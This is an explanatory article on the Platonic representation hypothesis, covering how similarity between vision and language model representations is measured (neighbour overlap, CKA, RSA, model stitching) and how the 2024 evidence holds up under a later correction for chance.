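# The Platonic Representation Hypothesis: Do AI Models Converge on a Shared Model of Reality?

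## What the hypothesis says and how similarity between models is measured

The Platonic representation hypothesis is a conjecture about neural networks, the trained mathematical functions behind current AI systems. A network turns every input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Two separately trained networks produce different numbers for the same input, but the hypothesis is that the pattern behind the numbers is becoming the same. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) described neural networks as "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The claim covers networks with different training objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images, text or audio).

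That sentence contains three claims. The first is that models become more alike as they grow larger and more capable. Low similarity today does not refute this, because the claim is about a trend. The second is that this also happens across modalities, so a model trained only on images and a model trained only on text become more alike too. The third is that the models are converging on a statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues use this term for a representation of the joint probability distribution over the events in the world that generate the data, or roughly, which things happen and how often they happen together.

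The three claims need different evidence. If strong models trained on the same data resemble each other, they may only have absorbed the same quirks of that dataset, as Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) points out. Similarity between models trained on different datasets is better evidence that they have learned something about the world behind the data, and similarity between a vision model and a language model is better still. But people took the photographs and wrote the sentences, so even those two models could both reflect what people tend to notice rather than the world itself.

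### Representations and kernels

Here, a representation is a function $f$ that assigns a vector (a list of numbers) to each input. Networks compute in layers, and researchers usually take the activations of a single layer as the vector, which has thousands of entries in a large model.

Two language models can be compared by looking at the distances between word vectors within each model. In one model, the vector for "dog" probably lies near the vector for "cat" and far from the vector for "jellyfish", and one can check whether the same is true in the other model. Comparing the two models' vectors for "dog" entry by entry is pointless, because the seventeenth number in one has no connection with the seventeenth number in the other, and the vectors may not have the same number of entries.

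The kernel makes this precise. It is the table of similarities between every pair of inputs, and Huh and colleagues fill it with inner products (multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results):

$$K(x_i,x_j)=\langle f(x_i),f(x_j)\rangle$$

For $n$ inputs, the kernel is an $n \times n$ table regardless of the length of the vectors, so any two models' kernels can be compared. Representational alignment is the similarity between two such tables. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, described it to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities". Representational alignment is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.

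Kernels omit some information by design. Rotating all of a model's vectors together leaves every inner product unchanged, so two models with identical kernels may still have entirely different individual neurons. Kernels also provide little information about behaviour. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of more than thirty ways to compare networks, warns that two models can give similar outputs while their internal representations differ.

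### Counting shared neighbours

The measure behind most of the evidence for the hypothesis is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, list its $k$ nearest neighbours in one model, then its $k$ nearest neighbours in the other, and count how many names appear on both lists. Divide by $k$ and average over all inputs:

$$m_{\mathrm{NN}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_f(i)\cap S_g(i)|}{k}$$

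Here $S_f(i)$ and $S_g(i)$ are the sets of the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$ in models $f$ and $g$. The gallery is the set of $n$ inputs from which these neighbours are drawn.

We can work through an example by hand if each vector has a single entry, so that every word is a point on a line. The positions below are invented, and $k=2$.

| Word | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
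|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 1 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| wolf | 1 | 5 | dog, cat | jellyfish, dog | 1 |
| cat | 3 | 0 | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 2 |
| octopus | 8 | 10 | jellyfish, cat | jellyfish, wolf | 1 |
| jellyfish | 10 | 7 | octopus, cat | wolf, octopus | 1 |

The models have seven of ten neighbours in common, so the overlap is 0.7. "Dog" counts as full agreement, although its nearest neighbour is "wolf" in A and "cat" in B, because the measure ignores the order of the neighbours.

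The overlap of 0.7 should be compared with what chance would produce. If the two models had nothing in common, any given neighbour from A's list would be on B's list with probability $k/(n-1)$, since B picks $k$ of the $n-1$ other items. The expected overlap is therefore also $k/(n-1)$. For five words and two neighbours that is 2/4, or 0.5, which makes 0.7 much less impressive. Huh and colleagues used $k=10$ and 1,024 image-caption pairs to compare vision and language models, so the overlap expected by chance was 10/1023, or about 0.0098. An overlap of 0.1 would be about ten times chance in their comparison, even though it would be far below chance in the five-word example.

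So a raw score can't be interpreted without $k$ and $n$. Other measures also have chance levels, but these are harder to express as a formula. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2026 reanalysis, estimates them by shuffling how items are paired across the two models and recomputing the score many times. It then reports calibrated scores, where zero means the similarity is no higher than random pairing could produce.

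Papers don't name these measures consistently. Jaccard similarity, which is closely related to neighbour overlap, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours on the two lists combined. On the table above, it gives 0.6 where the overlap gives 0.7. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "mutual nearest neighbours" to mean a pair of points from two different sets, each among the other's nearest. That definition requires distances between one model's vectors and another's, which neighbour overlap does not need.

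### Measures that use every distance

Neighbour overlap throws away most of the kernel. Two older measures keep all of it.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) goes back to work on kernel methods; Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought it to the comparison of neural networks. For kernels $K$ and $L$,

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^{2}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar L_{ij}^{2}}},\qquad \bar K=HKH,\quad \bar L=HLH$$

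The matrix $H=I-\frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$ centres each table by subtracting the averages from its rows and columns. The numerator multiplies the two centred tables entry by entry and sums the products. Apart from a constant factor, this sum is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic for dependence between two sets of variables. The denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, treated as vectors.

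Rotating a model's vectors or multiplying them all by one constant leaves the score unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues intended this. They proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear transformation gives the same score to any two representations whose rank equals the number of inputs. This is a problem in practice because vectors with thousands of entries can easily meet that condition on a gallery of about a thousand items.

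Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Write out each model's pairwise distances as one long list, with $n(n-1)/2$ entries, and correlate the lists:

$$m_{\mathrm{RSA}}=\mathrm{corr}\big(v(S),v(S')\big)$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the two tables of distances and $v$ strings out the entries below the diagonal. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, the neuroscientists who proposed RSA used a rank correlation for this step, which depends only on the order of the distances, but the method allows other choices.

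For the five words, the overlap was 0.7, CKA is 0.54, and RSA with an ordinary correlation is 0.31. The scores differ because the measures respond to different things, and two invented cases show how much they can differ.

Suppose one model places nine words on a line in three tight groups of three, with land mammals at 0, sea creatures at 10 and birds at 20. A second model swaps the sea creatures and the birds. With $k=2$, every word's nearest neighbours in both models are the other two members of its group, so the overlap is 1. CKA and RSA are lower because they also depend on how the groups are arranged. If distances inside the groups are negligible, CKA is 0.25 and RSA is 0.5.

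Suppose one model places 1,024 items in two tight, widely separated clumps of 512, and a second model keeps the same clumps but thoroughly reshuffles the items inside each. CKA and RSA stay close to 1, because the gap between the clumps dominates both, but the neighbour overlap at $k=10$ falls to about 0.02. CKA and RSA reflect the large-scale layout and the sizes or ordering of distances, none of which enters the neighbour count. Neighbour overlap depends on fine local detail, which can have little effect on a sum over all pairs. Whether models "converge" may depend on which of these kinds of similarity one means.

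Huh and colleagues show how to get from CKA to neighbour overlap. The numerator of CKA is a sum of products over all pairs of items. Restricting the sum to pairs in which the second item is among the first one's nearest neighbours in both models gives a local version of CKA. Replacing each remaining product with 1, as if all near neighbours were equally near, gives the number of shared neighbours, $n \cdot k \cdot m_{\mathrm{NN}}$.

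### Comparing a picture with a sentence

So far both models have received the same inputs. A vision model cannot read a sentence, and a language model that learned only from text cannot take in a photograph, so a comparison between them needs a bridge. Paired data provides it. Take $n$ images $x_i$, each with a caption $y_i$. Give the images to the vision model and the captions to the language model, and build one kernel from each:

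$$K_{\mathrm{img}}(i,j)=\langle f_{\mathrm{img}}(x_i),f_{\mathrm{img}}(x_j)\rangle,\qquad K_{\mathrm{text}}(i,j)=\langle f_{\mathrm{text}}(y_i),f_{\mathrm{text}}(y_j)\rangle$$

Both tables have one row per item, in the same order, so every measure above applies without change. None of them computes a distance between an image vector and a text vector. Suppose the photograph of a dog has the photographs of a wolf and a cat as neighbours. If the caption of the dog photograph has the captions of those same two photographs as neighbours, the models agree about that item. The pairing of images with captions is the only link between the two tables, so shuffling it gives a fair estimate of the score expected by chance.

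The pairing also limits what the test can show. A caption leaves out most of a picture, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different views of the world may carry different information. Touch, for example, could convey the shapes of objects but not their colours. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and a former adviser to three of the four authors, raised the opposite concern in Quanta Magazine. He noted that the Wikipedia images and captions in the 2024 test contain very similar information by design, and that most data does not translate so neatly.

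### Model stitching, Anna Karenina and the cave

Before kernels were used to measure similarity between models, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, cut image classifiers in two and joined the front of one to the back of another. They connected the halves with a "stitching layer", a linear map trained to translate one network's features into the other's. If the hybrid, which they call a "Franken-CNN", classifies images about as well as the original, the two networks carry compatible information at the cut.

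The receiving network, AlexNet, misclassified 43% of test images on its own. Hybrids without a trained stitching layer misclassified more than 99%, so the raw features were not interchangeable. With a stitching layer, the early layers of a network trained to recognise places instead of objects were nearly interchangeable with AlexNet's, but the later layers had specialised. The error was 43% when the networks were joined after the first layer, 47% after the second and 65% after the fifth.

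Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used this to test two extreme pictures of deep learning. In the "snowflakes" scenario, each successful network has its own incompatible internals. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's opening line about happy families being all alike, successful networks end up with roughly the same internals. They measured the stitching penalty, which is the rise in error after replacing a network's front layers with another's. The penalty was at most about 3 percentage points for networks that differed only in their random starting point. Networks trained with human labels and networks trained without labels could also replace each other's front layers, with a penalty of up to 5 points. Untrained front layers did badly, especially when the networks were joined at later layers, which is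 evidence that the stitching layer was translating between representations rather than learning the task itself.

CKA varied widely on the same comparisons. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 for the networks trained with and without labels, and could drop to 0 for networks trained from different starting points. Bansal and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why CKA and stitching disagree. If a thousand random, useless entries are added to every vector, CKA falls, but a stitching layer discards them. This is a fair argument for stitching, but it also points to a limitation. A low stitching penalty shows that a linear map can extract from one network what another needs for a particular task. The two networks may still arrange their inputs differently, and that arrangement is what a kernel records and what the Platonic hypothesis is about.

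Huh and colleagues define their hypothesis as the Anna Karenina scenario plus the condition that the representation on which strong models converge reflects a statistical model of the underlying reality. This condition explains the reference to Plato. In his allegory of the cave, prisoners see only the shadows that objects outside cast on a wall. The models correspond to the prisoners and the training data to the shadows, but what lies outside is the ordinary world, not Plato's realm of ideal forms. Convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that successive theories are converging on the truth, is a closer precedent.

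The paper grew out of conversations that began in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when larger models were clearly better at many tasks but it was unclear why. Minyoung Huh, then a graduate student in Phillip Isola's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started meeting regularly with Isola, Brian Cheung and Tongzhou Wang to discuss how scale affects models' internal representations. About a year later they decided to write up their argument, which they published in July 2024 as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Isola told Quanta Magazine that half the field thought the claim was obvious and the other half thought it was obviously wrong.

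Huh and colleagues first measured alignment with CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They then settled on neighbour overlap, arguing that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. The argument is reasonable, but they switched after the stricter measure, CKA, had given weak results. Neighbour overlap also leaves part of the hypothesis untested, because the endpoint they propose in their formal model fixes the similarity of every pair of events, including unrelated ones.

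## The 2024 measurements on vision and language models

Huh and colleagues tested their hypothesis on downloaded, pretrained models of various sizes. They compared vision models with each other, then language models with vision models, and then checked whether the language models most similar to a vision model also do best on language tasks. They did not follow any model through training, so "convergence" here means that larger or better models resemble each other more than smaller or worse ones do.

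### Seventy-eight vision models

If models converge as they improve, good models should be more alike than bad ones. Huh and colleagues rated 78 vision models on the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), a set of 19 image classification tasks from different domains. They left each network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its vectors, using at most 10,000 images per task. They counted a task as solved if a model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. For example, if the best model classified 60% of the images correctly, 48% was enough.

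Huh and colleagues then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and computed the average neighbour overlap within each group. They used 1,000 scene photographs from the Places-365 dataset and set $k$ to 10, so chance overlap would be about 0.01. Overlap was higher in the groups that solved more tasks. On a two-dimensional map of all 78 models, where more similar models lie closer together, the competent models formed a tight cluster and the weak ones were scattered.

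How much this shows depends on which models went in.

| Architecture | Number | Training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49 | Contrastive, on ImageNet-100, Places-365 and 47 other realistic or synthetic image sets |
| Vision transformer, tiny to giant | 17 | ImageNet-21K classification, masked autoencoding, DINO or CLIP, some with further training on ImageNet-12K |
| ResNet-50 | 11 | Contrastive, on ImageNet-1K, Places-365 and 9 synthetic image sets |
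| ResNet-50 | 1 | None (random weights) |

Nearly two thirds of the models are ResNet-18s, which are small 18-layer networks. They all had a contrastive objective, which trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one picture and dissimilar vectors to different pictures. They differ mainly in their training pictures, some of which were synthetic. The transformers include much larger networks trained on big collections of photographs.

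So the weak groups probably contain mostly small networks, many with unusual training data, and the strong groups mostly networks trained on a great many photographs. It would be unsurprising if the latter represented photographs of places more similarly, whatever else they had learned about the world. A cleaner test would compare equally good models trained on different data. Still, the transformers had quite different training tasks, such as naming the object in a picture, filling in hidden parts of the picture, or matching it with a caption, so a shared objective can't explain any resemblance between them.

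Huh and colleagues also ranked pairs of vision models by several other similarity measures and found that most of the rankings were highly correlated. This seems to conflict with their remark that CKA showed only a very weak trend even within one modality, and they don't explain the discrepancy. Perhaps CKA ranks the pairs in much the same order, but its scores rise less clearly with the models' competence.

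### From a photograph and a caption to one score

The comparison across modalities used 1,024 image-caption pairs from WIT, a dataset of Wikipedia images and their accompanying text. Computing a single score for two models from these pairs takes several steps, and some of the choices involved affected the result.

Huh and colleagues first computed one vector per layer for each image and each caption. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes a vector for each, plus an extra vector called the class token, which gathers information about the whole image. They used the class token to represent the image. A language model computes one vector per token (a word or part of a word), and they averaged these over the caption.

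The last token's vector alone gave no strong sign of alignment, even though it is the only one in these language models that can draw on the entire caption. This may be because a language model uses its last vector to predict what comes next, and almost anything could follow a complete caption. Huh and colleagues also tried placing the caption inside a prompt that breaks off just where the model would have to name what the image shows. The last token of that prompt gave trends similar to those from averaging, with slightly lower scores.

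Next, Huh and colleagues capped extreme values at the 95th percentile, because transformers tend to develop a few entries that are far larger than the rest. These entries can make different vectors look almost identical. For example, the inner product of (1, 2) and (2, −1) is zero, but if we add a third entry of 100 to each vector, the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9995. Capping every entry at 2 lowers the cosine to 0.44. They then divided each vector by its length, so that the inner product of two vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them and doesn't depend on their original lengths.

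The final step was to choose which layers to compare. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model should match which layer of a language model, so Huh and colleagues computed the neighbour overlap for every pair of layers and kept the highest score. They took this idea from Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares neural networks with brain recordings. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 require 768 comparisons. They also included a version that joined the features of different layers.

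*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap for every pair of layers on the same 1,024 pairs, using newer models. Agreement between vision and language appeared mainly in the later layers, but the final layers never gave the highest score and sometimes fell far below it, so comparing only the final layers would have understated the similarity. But searching for the highest of many scores biases the result upwards, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that this bias grows with the number of layers even when two models have nothing in common.

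### Language models against vision models

The language models came from the BLOOM, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA families. The vision models were transformers of various sizes, trained in five ways. Some learned to classify images from ImageNet-21K. Masked autoencoders (MAE) learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images, and DINOv2 learned from images without labels. CLIP learned to match images with their captions, and the fifth group consisted of CLIP models fine-tuned to classify images from ImageNet-12K.

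Quanta Magazine reports that the experiment used five vision models and 11 language models, though five is presumably the number of training methods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reuses the 1,024 pairs to compare 12 language models from the same families with 17 vision transformers, for a total of 204 model pairs.

Huh and colleagues plotted alignment against how well each language model predicts text. They measured prediction in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions. Better predictions give a lower number. Counting per byte rather than per token allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. The plotted score was 1 minus bits per byte on four million tokens of web text, so a model with 0.7 bits per byte scores 0.3.

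The relationship was roughly linear. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models, and better vision models shared more with the language models. This is the paper's most direct evidence that similarity between models trained only on text and models trained only on images rises with capability.

However, there are fewer independent observations than models. Models in one family share most of their training recipe, and two of the three families are closely related because OpenLLaMA is an open reproduction of LLaMA. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the models in the third family, BLOOM, were in fact BLOOMZ, a version with additional training after the main text-prediction stage. A difference between BLOOMZ and LLaMA could therefore reflect capability, training data or this extra stage. A rise from small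 to large models within one family is easier to attribute to scale.

All the scores also come from a single set of images and captions. Christopher Wolfram, a researcher at the University of Chicago who has studied similarity between language models, told Quanta Magazine that a test on one dataset doesn't show how the result generalises, and wondered what "some weirder dataset" would give. Isola agreed that the question was far from settled, but he finds cases where models converge more compelling than cases where they may not, because scientists look for universals. That is a sensible reason to study convergence, but a fair test of a general claim about neural networks has to give equal weight to the datasets where models disagree.

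#### Why CLIP scores higher

CLIP models aligned with language models better than the other vision models did. Language directly shaped CLIP's image representation, because its image network was trained alongside a text network to give an image and its caption matching vectors. CLIP should therefore score high if neighbour overlap measures shared meaning, which makes it a useful check on the method. Its high score is weak evidence for the hypothesis, which predicts agreement even when a vision model is trained without language.

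CLIP models became less aligned with language models after further training on ImageNet classification. A plausible explanation is that a classifier only needs to tell categories apart, while captions also describe places, events and relations between things. A network no longer trained to represent these may lose some of what it shared with a language model. The fall also shows that size alone does not determine alignment, since the number of parameters stayed the same. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only from systems that must do well at many tasks, so a fall after training on one narrow task is consistent with their hypothesis.

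### Commonsense and mathematics scores

Huh and colleagues reasoned that if models are approaching a more accurate representation of reality, the more aligned ones should also perform better. They compared each language model's alignment with DINOv2 to its scores on two tests. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description of an everyday situation. GSM8K consists of school-level math word problems. For this experiment they added the newer model families OLMo, Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral and Mixtral.

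HellaSwag scores rose linearly with alignment. GSM8K scores followed what the paper calls an "emergence"-like trend, staying low over much of the range and then climbing steeply. Koepke and colleagues later repeated the measurement on 19 language models from the 2024 paper and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in alignment that a straight line accounts for. Averaged over four sizes of DINOv2, $R^2$ was 0.75 for HellaSwag and 0.34 for GSM8K. The low figure for GSM8K does not necessarily mean the relationship is weak, because a straight line is a poor fit for a curve with a sharp bend.

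The experiment shows a correlation across models, although the paper's caption for this result reads that alignment "predicts downstream performance". Larger models with more training data tend to be better at nearly everything. If scale also raises alignment with vision models, alignment will correlate with mathematics scores even if what a model shares with DINOv2 does not help it do mathematics. Ruling this out would require comparing models of similar size and training that differ in alignment.

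Later results support this caution for mathematics. Herbst and colleagues measured the alignment of 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on several sets of captions. Scores on GSM8K, a math test, had no consistent positive correlation with alignment. But on a set of detailed captions, alignment correlated strongly with scores on ARC Challenge, a test of science questions ($r=0.73$). Herbst and colleagues suggest that science questions draw on knowledge about the world that images also contain, and that arithmetic draws on it much less. If they are right, alignment with vision models indicates a particular kind of competence and is a poor guide to general capability.

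### Between CKA and neighbour overlap

Huh and colleagues had preferred neighbour overlap to CKA because the exact similarity of unrelated things may not matter. They tested this explanation with a measure that lies between the two, centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA):

$$\mathrm{CKNNA}(K,L)=\frac{A(K,L)}{\sqrt{A(K,K)\,A(L,L)}},\qquad A(K,L)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha(i,j)\,\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}$$

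The numerator is the local version of CKA from the previous section, with $\alpha(i,j)$ equal to 1 for shared neighbours and 0 for all other pairs. In the denominator, each model is compared with itself, so all of its $k$ neighbours count. The score drops when the two models' lists of neighbours differ, and also when the lists match but the similarities between neighbours differ.

When $k$ is as large as the gallery, every pair counts and CKNNA becomes CKA, apart from each item's similarity to itself. When $k$ is small, CKNNA is close to neighbour overlap, but it still uses the sizes of the similarities. For the five animal words in the previous section, with $k=2$, CKNNA is 0.59, between the CKA of 0.54 and the overlap of 0.7.

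Huh and colleagues started with $k$ at the size of the whole gallery and gradually reduced it. With large $k$, the relationship between alignment and language-model quality was inconclusive. As $k$ shrank, alignment rose consistently with quality, across language models and across vision models with different training. The weak CKA result and the clear neighbour-overlap result therefore correspond to large and small $k$, and most of the 2024 trend concerns which items are close together.

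The graph doesn't show how large the effect is, because Huh and colleagues shifted the scores for each $k$ so that the smallest model was at zero and then divided them by the standard deviation. This makes the shapes of the curves comparable but removes their original scale, so a tiny but steady rise would look as big as a large one. They also report that the pattern across modalities varied with the similarity measure and with the task the vision models were trained on.

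The trend can persist, though, when a measure includes distant pairs. Koepke and colleagues also fitted lines for CKA and RSA on the 19 models, after correcting both for chance. With HellaSwag as the measure of capability, $R^2$ was only 0.21 for CKA but 0.60 for RSA, not far below the 0.75 for neighbour overlap. Like CKA, RSA uses every pair of items, but Koepke and colleagues computed it from the order of the distances, while a few dominant directions can largely determine CKA. The weak CKA trend may therefore have as much to do with how CKA weights similarities as with its use of distant pairs.

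### How much agreement is 0.16?

The highest alignment between a vision model and a language model in the 2024 paper was about 0.16 out of 1. On average, then, the models agreed on 1.6 of the ten neighbours, roughly sixteen times what chance would give for a single pair of layers. Subtracting chance and rescaling so that perfect agreement is still 1 barely changes it:

$$\frac{0.16-10/1023}{1-10/1023}\approx 0.15$$

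The comparison with chance is good evidence that the models have something in common, but it is a poor measure of how much. Chance overlap is so low in a gallery of a thousand items that a result can be many times higher than chance while most neighbours still differ. An average of 1.6 is also ambiguous, since every image might share one or two neighbours with its caption, or a minority might share many and the rest none.

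Huh and colleagues asked whether a score of 0.16 indicates strong alignment, with the remaining gap being "noise", or poor alignment "with major differences left to explain". They left the question open.

Herbst and colleagues have since measured other pairs of models on the same 1,024 images and captions, providing reference points. The table gives the score for the best pair of layers for each pair of models.

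| What was compared | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|
| Chance, for a single pair of layers | 0.01 |
| SigLIP 2: its image and text networks | 0.08 |
| DINOv3 (vision) and Qwen3-8B (language) | 0.14 |
| Highest vision-language score in Huh and colleagues | 0.16 |
| CLIP: its image and text networks | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B: images and text | 0.22 |
| Two language models | about 0.5 |
| Two vision models | 0.54 |

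SigLIP 2, CLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B all learned to represent images and text in a shared space, but their scores are a poor guide to the highest score one could hope for. Such systems learn to place an image closer to its own caption than to other captions, and they can do this without the image and caption having the same ten neighbours. Their scores also vary widely. The 0.16 reached by models that never saw each other's kind of data is most of the way to CLIP's score, while SigLIP 2, which had the same sort of training as CLIP, scores only half as high as DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B.

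Even two vision models given identical photographs share only about half of their neighbours, a score of 0.54, so 1 is an unrealistic target for any two separately trained networks. A cross-modal score of 0.14 to 0.16 is less than a third of 0.54, which seems a more achievable target. Some of the shortfall must come from the captions, which Herbst and colleagues describe as short and noisy in this dataset.

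The shared part also occupies little of each language model's representation. Herbst and colleagues compressed the vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. The original language-model vectors had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions, but about 100 were enough to preserve most of the alignment with DINOv2. Much stronger compression destroyed the alignment, so it depends on more than a handful of broad distinctions.

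The upward trend doesn't show how far the agreement will eventually go. Bits per byte has a floor because text is partly unpredictable, so the straight line in the vision-language experiment must end somewhere. The line could end far below the level of agreement that two vision models already reach.

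## Rerunning the measurements with a correction for chance

Larger models usually have longer vectors and more layers than smaller ones. Both can raise a similarity score even if two models have nothing in common, so a score that rises with model size is not by itself evidence of convergence. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić analysed the two effects in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and repeated the 2024 comparison of vision and language models with a correction for both. Neighbour overlap still rose with model size, but most of the upward trend in CKA disappeared. Two later papers dispute what these results imply.

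### Longer vectors raise CKA

Suppose two models assign every input a vector of random numbers. Their similarity ought to be zero, but CKA will be positive. Its numerator is, up to a constant, a sum of squared covariances, one for each pairing of an entry in the first model's vectors with an entry in the second's. Any finite sample contains small accidental covariances, and because CKA squares them, positive and negative ones can't cancel. If the entries are independent with variance 1, each squared covariance is $1/(n-1)$ on average. With $d_x$ and $d_y$ entries in the two models' vectors, the expected sum is

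$$\frac{d_x\,d_y}{n-1}$$

The denominator of CKA also grows with the length of the vectors, but more slowly. Gröger and colleagues show that the chance level of CKA therefore grows roughly as $d/n$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $n$ is the number of inputs. For two sets of random vectors of equal length, it is about $d/(n+d)$. With the 1,024 image-caption pairs of the 2024 test, the chance level is about 0.2 for vectors with 256 entries, 0.5 for 1,024 and 0.8 for 4,096.

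Random vectors with many dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, so their kernel has large entries on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else. Any two such kernels are similar, whatever the vectors represent.

Trained models don't produce random vectors, and their chance levels are lower than these figures, but the effect remains. Gröger and colleagues compared vision transformers within the same family, which differ mainly in size, on the 1,024 images. The chance level of CKA rose with the combined length of the two models' vectors (correlation 0.88). In the 2024 comparison, $d/n$ ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the effect could differ greatly between the smallest and largest models.

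Neighbour overlap does not have this problem, because its chance level, $k/(n-1)$, does not depend on the length of the vectors. RSA also stayed near zero in simulations with unrelated vectors, because it is a correlation, and chance correlations are negative as often as positive.

### The highest score from many layers

The 2024 scores are the highest from any pair of layers, and the more pairs there are, the more chances one of them has to score high by luck. If the chance scores have mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the expected maximum over $M$ layer pairs is at most

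$$\mu + C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant $C$. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 144 (two models with 12 layers each) would lie about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 768 (24 layers against 32) about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller.

Searching for the best-matching pair of layers has little effect on the chance level for neighbour overlap. With $k=10$ and 1,024 items, the standard deviation of the chance score is only about 0.001 if we treat the items as independent. Searching 768 layer pairs would raise the chance level from 0.010 to 0.013, a negligible increase compared with the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported. CKA is affected more, because models with more layers to search also tend to have longer vectors, which raise its chance score.

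### Shuffling the captions

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems with one procedure:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers, with each image matched to its own caption, and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one. Use the same shuffle for every layer of the language model.
3. Recompute all the scores and again keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times.
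5. Sort the observed score together with the shuffled ones, and take as the threshold $\tau$ the value that at most 5% of them exceed. With 500 shuffles, this is the 476th smallest of 501 values.

The calibrated score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\mathrm{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\;0\right)$$

A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and perfect similarity still scores 1. Shuffling changes which rows of the two kernels are paired but leaves each model's geometry intact. The threshold therefore reflects the two models' actual vectors, which a general formula for random numbers could not do. On artificial data with two unrelated sides, calibrated scores rose above zero in at most about 5% of cases, as intended.

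The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Measure and model | Observed | Threshold | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, smaller model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| CKA, larger model | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Neighbour overlap, smaller model | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.09 |
| Neighbour overlap, larger model | 0.15 | 0.012 | 0.14 |

The larger model has a higher raw CKA than the smaller one, but its threshold is higher by an even larger margin, so its calibrated score is lower. For neighbour overlap, both models have the same threshold, so calibration doesn't change which one scores higher.

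### The 204 model pairs again

Gröger and colleagues reran the measurements on the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions, using 12 language models and 17 vision models. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between a language model's capability rank and its similarity to the vision models. They also included Procrustes distance, which rotates one model's points to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the mismatch that remains. This takes a lot of computation, so they calculated it only for the 48 pairs with DINOv2.

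| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, $k=10$ | 0.87 | 0.87 |

A correlation of 0.45 is weak evidence of a trend, because the 204 pairs contain only 12 language models, and with 12 independent observations a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap. By CKA, then, vision and language models share some large-scale geometry, but there is little sign that better language models share more of it.

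This does less damage to the 2024 paper than it may seem, because Huh and colleagues had found only a very weak CKA trend and built their case on neighbour overlap, which calibration barely changes. A small, steady rise in CKA scores could be called very weak and still give a raw correlation of 0.86, since correlation measures how consistently scores rise rather than how much.

Koepke and colleagues' chance-corrected result for CKA is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.46, close to the 0.45 here, although they used different models and a different measure of capability. Their result for RSA is equivalent to about 0.77, and the rerun's list of trends doesn't include RSA. So the trend may disappear only for CKA and similar measures, rather than for global comparisons in general.

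### The Aristotelian hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an Aristotelian one, under which models converge to "shared local neighborhood relationships". The name refers to Plato's student Aristotle, who discussed relations between things in his *Categories*. The new hypothesis is weaker because two models that agreed on every distance would also agree on every item's neighbours, but models can share neighbours without agreeing on distances. Gröger and colleagues present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation.

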